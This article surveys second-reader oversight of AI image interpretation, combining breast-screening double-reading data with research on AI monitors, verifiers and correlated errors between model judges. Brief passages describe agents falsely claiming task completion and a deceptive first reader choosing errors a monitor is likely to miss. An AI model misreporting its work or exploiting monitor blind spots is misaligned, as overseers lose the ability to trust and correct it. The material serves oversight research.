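# Second-reader oversight of AI outputs based on images

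## What a second reader is and what it has to check

In second-reader oversight, a person or a model re-examines a case after an AI system has interpreted an image, to catch errors before anyone relies on the result. The AI system may have described a medical scan, read a value off a chart or operated a computer from screenshots. The person or model that produced the original reading is the first reader, and the one that checks it is the second. Breast screening programmes in Europe have used second readers on mammograms (X-rays of the breast) for decades, and their records cover millions of examinations. AI developers now build similar checks, often with one model checking another.

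A children's growth chart shows why this check is harder than it looks. The chart plots height against age, with one curve for each percentile. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100 chart-reading tasks written by working professionals, includes a task in which AI models must find the 50th-percentile height for a four-year-old girl, to the nearest half centimetre. The answer is 101.0 cm, and the experts accepted anything from 100 to 101 cm. One leading model followed the correct curve to the correct age but reported 101.5 cm, just above the accepted range.

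Suppose a checker receives this answer without the chart. The model named the right curve and age and rounded as the question required, and 101.5 cm is an ordinary height for a four-year-old girl, so the checker would find no reason to object. With the chart, the same checker could trace the curve and see the mistake.

Garre and colleagues often found that a model followed a sound procedure but misread one value and so reached a wrong final answer. Because most of the steps are correct, they write, the error is "easy to miss on inspection". Longer reasoning did not reliably fix the error, since the model often worked out the consequences of the misread value without ever going back to the chart. The best of the 30 model configurations they tested in July 2026 passed 45.0% of trials. The benchmark kept only tasks on which at least one leading model had failed, so this figure is not an estimate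 of how often models misread charts in general.

Misreading a growth chart by half a centimetre will seldom hurt anyone, but the same kind of error on a chest X-ray can. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) includes a case in which one model's report left out a large pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and another in which a different model reported one that did not exist.

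A checker without the image can still succeed if it already has the answer. The automatic grader in *Chartography* never receives the chart; it compares each response with the experts' answer and their acceptable range. A hospital or engineering firm using a model has no such answers to compare against.

### Models, agents and monitors

The first readers in these examples are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text or actions. Some of them interpret a single picture. Others work as computer-using agents: the model receives an instruction, looks at a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click or some typing, receives the next screenshot, and continues until it stops and reports the result. The record of such a run is its trajectory. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write it as

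τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T),

where s_t is the screenshot at step t and a_t the action. Filling in a form may take a handful of steps, a long workflow hundreds. Many trajectories also contain the agent's written reasoning.

A monitor is any model that checks another model's output. Researchers tend to call it a judge when it scores answers and a verifier when it decides whether an agent completed its task. Rosset and colleagues write a verifier as a function V(g, τ) of the goal g and the trajectory τ. In the simplest case, it returns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

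A statement is grounded if the image supports it, rather than the surrounding text or a general expectation of what such images contain. A monitor is image-blind if it receives no image or behaves as if it had received none.

### The vocabulary of screening

Most of the clinical evidence on second readers comes from breast screening, which uses terms with exact meanings. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed up 99,013 consecutive screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands for about two years. Their counts can be used to define nearly all of these terms.

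To recall a woman is to call her back for more tests. The programme recalled 3,562 women, a recall rate of 3.6%. Of these, 704 had breast cancer and 2,858 did not. Another 162 women had interval cancers, meaning cancers that came to light after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. Three measures follow, the second of them calculated here from the published counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found: 704 ÷ (704 + 162), or 81%.
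- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme did not recall: 95,289 ÷ 98,147, or 97%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who had cancer: 704 ÷ 3,562, or 20%.

In machine learning the word "recall" is a name for sensitivity, which has nothing to do with calling anyone back.

Four recalls in five were false alarms, despite a specificity of 97%, because the disease was rare. Fewer than nine women in a thousand had cancer, so even a small error rate among the rest produced more recalls than the cancers did. If a monitor with the same sensitivity and specificity checked AI outputs of which half were faulty, about 97% of its flags would be correct. A monitor's positive predictive value on a test set full of errors is therefore a poor guide to how often its flags will be correct in use, where errors may be rare.

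No single measure is enough to judge a programme, because a reader could avoid missing any cancers by recalling everyone for further tests. The National Health Service (NHS) in England therefore sets standards for recall rates, positive predictive value and interval cancers together. Its *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* warns that high recall rates cause needless anxiety and put an avoidable burden on the clinics that do the further tests.

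Many interval cancers are not misses, although they are the usual evidence of what readers missed. *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers*, another NHS document, defines them only by timing, as cancers diagnosed between scheduled screens in women who had a normal result, so they include some tumours that grew after the screen. According to *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, of every 100 interval cancers that review teams examine, 80 followed a normal mammogram, 13 would not have been detected by most screeners, and 7 would have been. If the same shares held in the Dutch region, roughly 30 of its 162 interval cancers had left some sign on the mammogram that readers overlooked. The comparison is loose because the English screening interval is three years and the Dutch interval is two.

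AI outputs lack even this imperfect record. A missed cancer is usually found eventually, but a misread chart value, once accepted, may never be found unless someone audits accepted outputs against the original images.

In single reading, one reader decides, while in double reading, two readers examine each case. Double reading is blinded if the second reader does not know the first reader's opinion, and non-blinded otherwise. Coolen and colleagues call non-blinded reading "independent", which is nearly the opposite of the word's everyday meaning and can mislead anyone comparing studies. A blinded reader still sees the whole image, whereas an image-blind monitor does not use it.

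In arbitration, a third reader or a panel decides cases on which two readers disagree. Double reading with a third reader as arbiter is the European standard, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, while single reading is the norm in the United States. The Dutch region that Coolen and colleagues studied had no arbitration, and one reader's vote for recall was enough.

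### Two meanings of "positive"

In cancer screening, a positive result means the reader suspects cancer. In many papers on agents, "positive" means success, because their verifiers check whether a run succeeded. In *VeriCUA*, a verifier for computer-using agents, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) count it as a false positive when the verifier accepts a failed run as successful, and Rosset and colleagues do the same. A radiologist would call the equivalent error a false negative. But *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tests how well a detector flags failed runs, so "positive" there means failure, which matches the medical usage. Calling an undetected problem a "miss" and a wrongly reported one a "false alarm" avoids the confusion.

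| Event | Plain name | Screening | Agent papers where positive means success | Agent papers where positive means failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cancer or a faulty output gets through | Miss | False negative | False positive | False negative |
| The check flags a healthy person or a sound output | False alarm | False positive | False negative | False positive |
| Share of cancers or faults that the check catches | Detection | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall |

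This difference affects what headline results mean. Rosset and colleagues report that their verifier brought false positive rates down to near zero, so it accepted hardly any failed runs. The rate does not measure how often the verifier rejected good work. The denominators also differ. Coolen and colleagues give the false positive rate as false alarms per 1,000 women screened, whereas Rosset and colleagues give it as the share of failed runs that the verifier accepted.

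### Four kinds of fault

A monitor may face misperception, a mirage, a false claim of completion, or deliberate deception. They differ in the evidence that a checker needs.

Misperception is a wrong reading of an image that the model did receive. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, studied the reasoning of 2025 models on difficult scans and distinguished under-detection (overlooking a finding), over-detection (reporting one that is absent) and mislocalization (putting it in the wrong place). *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) instead separates misinterpreted findings from invented ones, which it calls visual hallucinations. The second reader's remedy for any of these errors is to look at the relevant part of the image.

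Agents make such errors too. In one run that Rosset and colleagues describe, an agent had to find out how well an image-captioning model performed. It opened the right research paper, whose abstract gave an improvement of 2.8% on a standard caption score, but reported 6.2%. Both numbers are believable, so a second reader has to check the screenshot to tell which is right.

A mirage is a confident description of visual content by a model that received no relevant image. For example, a model may suggest melanoma when a skin photograph has failed to upload. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues introduced the term in *Mirage* (2026) and distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to material it has. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also applies the term to cases where the model receives a blank image or an unrelated scan, and stresses that nothing about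 the response looks anomalous.

A checker cannot detect a mirage from the text alone. In the simplest case, it can use a log of the model's inputs to see whether an image arrived, without studying the image itself. Detection is harder when a model receives the right image but answers as if it had not. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats this as impossible to observe directly in the output, and estimates it by comparing the model's answers with and without the image.

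A false claim of completion is an agent's report that it has done a task when it has not. Typical causes, according to Sun and colleagues, are an unsaved edit, an operation that fails without a visible warning, and an instruction that the agent carried out only in part. They distinguish attested evidence from asserted evidence. Attested evidence is an observation of the task's state, such as a screenshot taken after the action or the contents of a saved file. Asserted evidence is the agent's own statement or intention, including its message that the work is finished. In their system, asserted evidence can suggest where to look next but cannot by itself establish that the agent met a requirement.

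A verifier can sometimes refute a claim from the text alone. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, an agent asked to list maps of Brooklyn neighbourhoods found the right page and extracted the names, but left the list out of its final answer. Refuting other false claims requires a screenshot. For some, the verifier has to open the file, because a screen can display edited text that the program never wrote to disk.

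Deliberate deception can take the form of any of the other faults. A model might knowingly misdescribe a scan or report work it has not done. The second reader can expose a false statement about an image by comparing it with the image, whether or not the first reader intended the error. But a deceptive first reader may choose errors that the second reader is likely to overlook.

Some errors are visible in the text of a report. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) mentions measurement typos and disagreements between the detailed findings and the summary. But a report can omit a finding, or include one that the image does not support, without any contradiction in the text.

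Cheng and colleagues designed a test in which a checker that reads only the report is right in exactly half the cases, however capable it is. They took pairs of real reports, one affirming a given finding and one not affirming it, and matched each report with two sets of scores that an image classifier had produced for other patients' X-rays, one high for the finding and one low. Two of the four combinations are consistent and two are not, and each report appears once in each group. A text-only checker has to give the same answer both times, so it gets one right and one wrong. In an earlier version of the test, they had inserted errors into the text of reports, and a model that saw only the reports scored well. Good results on inserted errors are therefore weak evidence that a text-only checker can find real omissions by a radiologist or a model.

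### Three design choices

Anyone who sets up a second reading has to decide whether the second reader sees the first verdict before making its own. A radiologist can read a mammogram without knowing a colleague's opinion, and a monitor can answer the original question from the image before it receives the first reader's answer, then compare the two. Alternatively, the monitor can be shown the finished report and asked whether it is correct. Rosset and colleagues had human annotators judge each agent run first without the verifier's verdict and then with it.

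Second readers also differ in how much of the image they see. In screening, both readers have the full set of mammograms, so it offers no real precedent for monitors, which may get much less. Cheng and colleagues gave their checker nine numerical scores in place of the X-ray. Rosset and colleagues compared their own agent verifier with two others that receive different inputs. WebVoyager's verifier takes the screenshots and the agent's final answer, without the history of actions. WebJudge takes a selection of screenshots and the full history, without the final answer.

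These two choices constrain each other. A monitor that receives only the first reader's report cannot read the case blinded, because blinded reading requires separate access to the image or to other evidence about what the image contains.

Finally, there must be a way to settle disagreements between readers. A programme can recall on any disagreement, as the Dutch region did, or send the case to arbitration. With AI monitors, a person, another model or a fixed rule may decide. Sun and colleagues use a rule under which a run succeeds if attested evidence supports every mandatory requirement and fails if separate checks refute any one of them. If the evidence establishes neither result and the verifier has access to the live machine, the verifier abstains. Abstention keeps unsupported verdicts out of training data, but if a user is waiting for the result, somebody still has to settle the case.

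## How much a second reading adds, and why it depends on independent errors

A second reading helps only where the first reader is wrong and the second is right. In breast screening, researchers can count such cases because follow-up eventually shows which women had cancer. Coolen and colleagues did so for 99,013 Dutch examinations. Two radiologists from a team of 13 read each examination blinded, and every member read at least 10,000 mammograms a year.

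The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not.

| | First reader alone | Both readers | Added by the second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 (3.0%) | 3,540 (3.6%) | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 (6.2 per 1,000) | 698 (7.0 per 1,000) | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 (23.4 per 1,000) | 2,842 (28.7 per 1,000) | 530 |
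| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 21.0% | 19.7% | 13.4% |

The figure of 24.4 false alarms per 1,000 for the first reader in the Dutch paper's abstract is a misprint. The totals here are slightly lower than the programme's 3,562 recalls and 704 cancers because Coolen and colleagues excluded 22 women, six of them with cancer, whom neither radiologist had recalled. A supervising radiologist called these women back because the mammographer who took the images had raised a concern.

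The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13%. For each extra cancer, the second reader did about 1,200 additional readings and raised 6.5 false alarms, compared with 3.8 false alarms per cancer for the first reader. Diminishing returns are expected because the first reader had already picked out the more obvious cases. The second reader's extra recalls included a larger share of architectural distortions, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape without a visible lump.

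Two features of the programme complicate the comparison. Coolen and colleagues could not tell whether the radiologists would have read the same way without a colleague to catch what they missed. If first readers are less careful because someone else will look, the 82 extra cancers overstate what a programme gains by moving from one reader to two. Also, although neither radiologist knew the other's verdict, both could see whether the mammographer would have recalled the woman.

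The Dutch rule also limits how useful these figures are to a designer of AI monitors. One vote was enough for a recall, so the second reader could add recalls but never cancel one, and all 2,312 of the first reader's false alarms stood. The Dutch counts therefore measure only how well a second reader catches omissions. A monitor would also be expected to catch false alarms, such as an AI system reporting a collapsed lung where there is none.

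### Disputed benefits

Paul Taylor and Henry Potts pooled 17 comparisons of double with single reading in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (2008). Double reading raised both cancer detection and recalls. Where programmes used arbitration, detection rose (confidence interval for the odds ratio 1.02 to 1.15) but recalls fell (0.92 to 0.96). The effect on recalls varied considerably between studies. An arbiter can cancel a recall that only one reader wanted, and researchers have since examined this effect in an English cohort of 805,206 women.

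Taylor and Potts also pooled ten studies of computer-aided detection, software that assists a single radiologist. The software increased recalls, with no clear gain in detection. These programs long predate current AI models, so the result is a poor guide to what a modern model could add.

Margarita Posso and colleagues in Spain doubted that double reading was worthwhile after pooling four studies covering 77,507 digital mammograms, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Double reading mammograms* (2017). Double reading found 6.01 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 5.65 for single reading, and produced 47.03 false alarms per 1,000, compared with 40.60. They judged the detection rates similar and argued that double reading seemed to raise costs for little benefit. They also cautioned that the studies were few and dissimilar, and that single reading may have looked better than it would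 elsewhere because the radiologists were highly trained.

Posso's Spanish screening data showed the same pattern, with 4.2 to 4.8 cancers per 1,000 for single reading and 4.6 to 5.2 for double. Coolen and colleagues attributed the difference from their own results mainly to programme design and partly to their larger number of examinations. The Spanish programme used consensus and arbitration, and fewer than 10% of the women it recalled had cancer.

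The two sides' estimates are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Posso's pooled figures, double reading found 6% more cancers. The evidence review for the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) combined seven cohort studies, including Posso's, with a total of 593,318 mammograms. It estimated that double reading with consensus or arbitration found 8% more cancers, with a confidence interval of 3% to 14%. A difference of that size is easy to miss in a sample of 77,507. Ten members of the guideline panel called the benefits small, nine called them moderate and one abstained. The panel noted larger benefits where readers were less experienced. Where both readers read 5,000 or more mammograms a year, double reading increased recalls and false alarms.

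It is also unclear how much patients benefit from the extra cancers a second reader finds. Of the 82 extra Dutch cancers, 21 were ductal carcinoma in situ, which has not spread beyond the milk ducts, and 61 were invasive. Among the invasive cancers, 59% were of the lowest grade, in which the cells still look fairly normal, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Coolen and colleagues suggest that catching cancers this early may save lives, but also that some of these tumours might never have caused illness, in which case the second reader added to overdiagnosis.

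Interval cancers offer a way to test the second interpretation. A harmless tumour would not normally come to light between screens, so if second readers found only harmless tumours, interval cancers would not become rarer. In three of the cohort studies that the European Commission pooled, double reading reduced interval cancers by 22%, from about 220 to 172 per 100,000 examinations, so at least some of the extra cancers were probably worth finding. But all three studies used film, and their follow-up periods differed. The Dutch study cannot show whether double reading also reduces interval cancers with digital images, because every woman in it had two readings, which leaves no single-reading group for comparison.

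### The joint miss rate

What a second reader adds depends on how often both readers miss the same case. For any case that contains a fault, let M₁ equal 1 if the first reader misses it and 0 otherwise, and define M₂ in the same way for the second reader. Their averages over all faulty cases are the miss rates m₁ and m₂. The product M₁M₂ equals 1 only when both readers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. By the definition of covariance,

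P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + Cov(M₁, M₂).

The first term is the joint miss rate that independent readers would have. The second grows as their errors coincide, and with ρ for the correlation between the two sets of misses it can be written

Cov(M₁, M₂) = ρ √[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)].

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) apply the same formula to pairs of AI models that judge the same claims in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They point out that the rate at which both models wrongly accept a false claim can't exceed the lower of their individual rates. If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both accept 0.5% when their errors are independent and 5% when their errors overlap as much as possible. Maximum overlap therefore lets through ten times as many errors as independence does, even though each model's accuracy is the same.

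An overseer mostly wants to know what share of the first reader's misses the second will catch. This share is 1 − P(both miss)/m₁, where m₁ is the first reader's miss rate. If the two readers' errors are independent, it equals 1 − m₂, the second reader's overall catch rate, because the second reader does as well on the cases the first missed as on any others.

Coolen and colleagues did not calculate the joint miss rate, so the rough calculation here uses their counts. Of the 866 known cancers, the first reader missed 250, or 28.9%. Both readers missed 168, or 19.4%: the 162 interval cancers and the six found through the mammographer. The second reader's own miss rate is unknown, because the paper does not report how many of the first reader's 616 cancers the second also recalled. If the two were equally skilled, independent errors would give a joint miss rate of 0.289², or 8.3%, which is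 about 72 cancers. The actual number was more than twice that, which under the same assumption implies a correlation of about 0.54 between the two readers' misses.

The second reader caught 33% of the cancers that the first had missed, whereas an equally skilled independent reader would have caught 71%. Assuming equal skill makes little difference to the conclusion, because independent errors would produce 168 joint misses only if the second reader missed two thirds of all the cancers.

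Some of this dependence comes from cancers that neither radiologist could have detected. A tumour that grew after the examination counts as a joint miss however independently they read. If 80% of the Dutch interval cancers followed a normal mammogram, as in the English reviews described earlier, about 130 of the 162 were undetectable at screening. Excluding them leaves 736 cancers, of which the first reader missed 120 and both readers missed 38. The joint miss rate is then 5.2%, compared with 2.7% if their errors were independent, and the correlation falls to about 0.18. On these figures, the second reader caught 68% of the first reader's avoidable misses. The English percentage may not apply to a Dutch programme, but the calculation shows that undetectable cases can greatly inflate the apparent dependence.

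The same effect appears in milder form whenever some cases are harder than others. Suppose that each case has its own probability q of defeating a reader, and that two readers miss it independently with that probability. The joint miss rate is then the average of q², which equals the square of the average plus the variance of q:

P(both miss) = (mean of q)² + variance of q.

The variance of q replaces the covariance, even though the readers share no weaknesses beyond finding the same cases hard. A tumour that is invisible at screening is a case with q = 1.

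In AI monitoring, the remedy for dependent errors depends on their cause. If both models fail because a screenshot is blurred or a scan was cropped, a better image may help, but replacing the second model will not. If they fail because they learned the same mistaken expectation, the image is already good enough, and a different second model is needed. Showing the second model the first one's verdict can also make their errors more dependent, if the second tends to go along with it.

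### How often models make the same mistake

AI models have no follow-up records like the Dutch ones, so researchers give them test questions with known answers and count how often the models get the same question wrong.

Questions usually have several possible wrong answers, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree. If one model misreads a height on a growth chart as 101.5 cm and another misreads it as 103 cm, the disagreement is enough to flag the error. A monitor that answers the question itself and compares the results misses an error only when it gives the same wrong answer.

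*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 language models, such pairs matched 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies.

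Shared errors bias a judge's scores. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated models more accurate than itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked more closely at such judges. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for that. Theirs is

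κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the agreement observed between two models and c_exp the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. It treats different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of how much probability each model gave to each option. A value of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent ones would.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 other models, without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the marked models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more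 capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

These findings are correlations, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, and both 2025 studies rest on text models that newer ones have since replaced. Work from 2026 suggests that the problem has persisted. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on pairs of sentences, asking for example whether one follows from the other. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to convert k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

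n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄),

where φ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. On the main dataset φ̄ was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

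Kohli also checked whether shared difficulty could explain the result, as invisible tumours partly do in screening. Grouping the items by how much the human annotators disagreed accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with finer groups. Most of the overlap seems to come from something the models have in common, although human disagreement may be a poor measure of what models find hard. Human annotators were more varied, with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets by the same formula. This is one reason to keep some human second readers, even where a model is just as accurate on its own.

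In larger groups, the correlation between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations implied. No method that selects one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the model most likely to be right, can succeed on such problems. A monitor that only flags possible errors can still catch some of these failures, because the models can be wrong in different ways and their disagreement is a sign of error. Chen also tested a pool of models on graduate-level science questions that required free-text answers, the form most image descriptions take, instead of a choice from a list. All the models in the pool failed on the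 same 12.7% of these questions.

Evidence on models that read images is thinner. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families on three sets of questions about images. By a related measure, the 17 models were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters. On everyday questions about photographs, the correlation between models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. A vote weighted by accuracy was right 86.7% of the time, only 0.4 points more than the best single model. Always choosing the best available answer would have reached 95.1%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but was outvoted.

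Bugaud gave each family a single vote, which recovered about a third of the accuracy lost on those questions but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on a much larger group of easy ones. A trained method did better, improving on the weighted vote by 0.6 to 2.5 points, depending on the question set. It scored each candidate answer by how many models and families supported it and how good those models were.

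*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence. It compares open models on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and shows that errors are highly correlated between models with the same architecture but only weakly correlated between models with different architectures. These results may differ from Bugaud's because of the choice of models and questions, or because of mistakes in the answer keys. A wrong key marks every model that answers correctly as wrong, which makes the models' errors look more alike than they are.

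Some shared errors have little to do with the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) documents 11 questions on which three independently trained vision-language models ignored the image and gave the same confident wrong answer. A monitor from another developer may therefore agree with the first reader for reasons that don't come from the image, though 11 cases cannot show how common this is.

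### Choosing a second model

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a second model from a different family, as is usually advised, did not reliably reduce how often both models accepted a false statement. They tested 15 open models on true and false statements in text, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained for the purpose. Pairing across families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

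Suppose two models each miss 20% of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. By the joint-miss formula, both models miss 9.8% of faults. Replacing the second model with an equally good one from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the original correlation but using a second model that misses 15% has almost the same effect, at 8.1%. If the model from the other family misses 25% instead, the joint rate is 9.5% and nearly all of the benefit is lost. A buyer choosing a monitor would do better to measure joint misses on a sample of known errors than to rely on the developers' names.

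Often no such sample exists, so Gorbett and colleagues propose asking each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, we know they share an error even without an answer key. The frequency of such cases sets a minimum for the rate of shared error.

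The minimum can be far too low, because the method misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. They worked only with text, but the check could be adapted to charts by asking a model whether a line ends above 50 and, separately, whether it ends at 50 or below.

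### Committees of deliberately different judges

Several teams tried to build varied judges for SHROOM-Visions 2026, a competition in detecting unsupported statements about images. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the task, in which a system receives an image, a question and a vision-language model's response. For each character of the response, the system estimates the probability that the character belongs to a passage that the image does not support. It also names the type of error, such as an invented object or a wrong count. One main score is the correlation between these probabilities and human annotators' marks, in English, French, Italian and Chinese.

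Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, used five judges built on models from four families. They trained four of the judges, each on a different sample of the data so that their errors would overlap less, and gave the fifth only a few worked examples. Each judge marked unsupported passages on its own, and a passage counted as unsupported if at least two judges had marked it. The table shows the correlation score on examples held back from training.

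| Committee keeps a passage marked by | English | French | Italian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Best single judge) | 0.434 | 0.456 | 0.495 | 0.517 |
| At least one judge | 0.413 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.494 |
| At least two judges | 0.459 | 0.483 | 0.536 | 0.541 |
| At least three judges | 0.444 | 0.478 | 0.505 | 0.523 |
| At least four judges | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.467 | 0.494 |

With the two-vote rule, the committee beat its best member by 0.02 to 0.04 in every language. Accepting any single vote, as the Dutch screening region did, was worse than using the best judge alone in three of the four languages. The team chose the two-vote rule on these same examples, which may slightly inflate its scores. But it also beat the three-vote rule in every language on the competition's hidden test, where the committee ranked first in French, Italian and Chinese.

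The number of judges who marked a passage was related to how many human annotators marked it. On average, 0.1 of the three annotators marked a character that none of the five judges had marked, compared with 2.1 for a character that all five had marked. A monitor could use this count to decide which passages a person should look at first.

It is unclear how much the separate training samples contributed, because Ehsan and colleagues compare the committee with its individual members, not with a committee trained on one common sample. They also built probes that detect errors from a model's internal activity, and these came close to the single judges on some scores. Adding the probes to the committee brought no overall improvement, which the team attributes to their errors being highly correlated with those of the existing judges.

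Schwartz (2026), in *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions*, combined two models from one family, a small one trained for the task and one about a hundred times larger that worked from instructions alone. To make their errors differ, Schwartz trained the small model on artificial examples of unsupported statements generated by the large one. This only slightly raised the share of word fragments on which the two disagreed, from 28.9% to 30.1%.

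The reasoning behind this design comes from an identity for averaged predictions. If f̄ is the average of several predictions fᵢ and y is the true value, then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The squared error of a committee's average equals the members' average squared error minus their spread, so more disagreement lowers the committee's error if the members' average error stays the same. But this identity guarantees an improvement only over the average member. A committee with one strong judge and several weak ones can do worse than the strong judge alone, as Kohli's panel did on two datasets. Schwartz used the identity only as a guide because the competition's score is a correlation, not a squared error.

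On Schwartz's validation data, combining the models made almost no difference (0.470, against 0.467 for the small model alone). On the hidden test, the combination scored about 0.03 higher than the small model and 0.13 higher than the large one. Schwartz suspects that the validation data has noisy labels. The large model had scored no better on that data than a system that never marks anything. Each configuration was trained only once, so chance could account for some of these differences.

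The competition is weak evidence about which design is best. The top English entry came from a team that also used ensembles of judges, but its rank varied between first and tenth when Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test questions. The human marks are also uncertain. In the training data, only one of three annotators had marked at least 80% of the characters labelled as unsupported. Comparisons between a committee and its own members are more useful, and they show modest gains.

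The two-vote rule also has a weakness that an average score can hide. Ehsan and colleagues warn that a long, fluent passage of invented detail may go undetected if several judges do not confidently recognise it as false. When only one judge notices the error, the others outvote that judge and the passage is accepted.

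## Whether the second reader should see the first verdict

Two readers who would make different mistakes on their own can end up making the same ones if one sees the other's verdict. Radiologists call this alliterative error. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1967 monograph by M. J. Smith. Smith explained that a reader who looks up an earlier result before forming an opinion tends to adopt the same position. The second reader therefore tends to repeat the first's mistakes, whether a missed abnormality or a harmless finding taken too seriously. In the joint-miss formula, a visible verdict raises the covariance between the two readers' misses even though neither has become less skilled.

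Seeing the first verdict can also help the second reader. A mark on an image may point to something they overlooked, and knowing what the first reader claimed lets them check that particular claim. Blinding the second reader gives up this help, at least at first, to keep the readings independent.

### Blinding in English breast screening

Cooper and colleagues used the records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between 2012 and 2014. The screening software could hide the first reader's opinion by showing only the word "Entered", and readers used this setting for 34% of the women. All centres sent disagreements to arbitration.

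When the first reader recalled a woman, the second reader also recalled her in 69.8% of cases if blinded to the first verdict and 74.7% if not. When the first reader did not recall her, the second reader recalled her in 2.33% of cases if blinded and 2.32% if not. These estimates are for a woman's first screen and come from a statistical model that allowed for differences between readers and centres. In the raw counts for all screens, blinded second readers disagreed with 38.6% of the first readers' recalls, and unblinded ones disagreed with 33.0%.

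This pattern suggests that seeing the first verdict influenced the second readers. If second readers at centres without blinding had just been more inclined to recall women, they would also have recalled more of those whom the first reader had passed. The rarity of recalls may explain why only they had an effect. First readers passed about 95 women in 100, so second readers learned little from a "normal" verdict but could take a recall as a sign that there was something to find.

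It is less certain that blinding improved screening results. The table gives the raw figures, along with the share of the first reader's recalls that were cancers, calculated here from the published counts.

| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's recall rate | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Second reader's recall rate | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Final recall rate, after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
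| Share of first reader's recalls that were cancers | 15.8% | 14.5% |
| Share of final recalls that were cancers | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Specificity | 96.9% | 96.7% |

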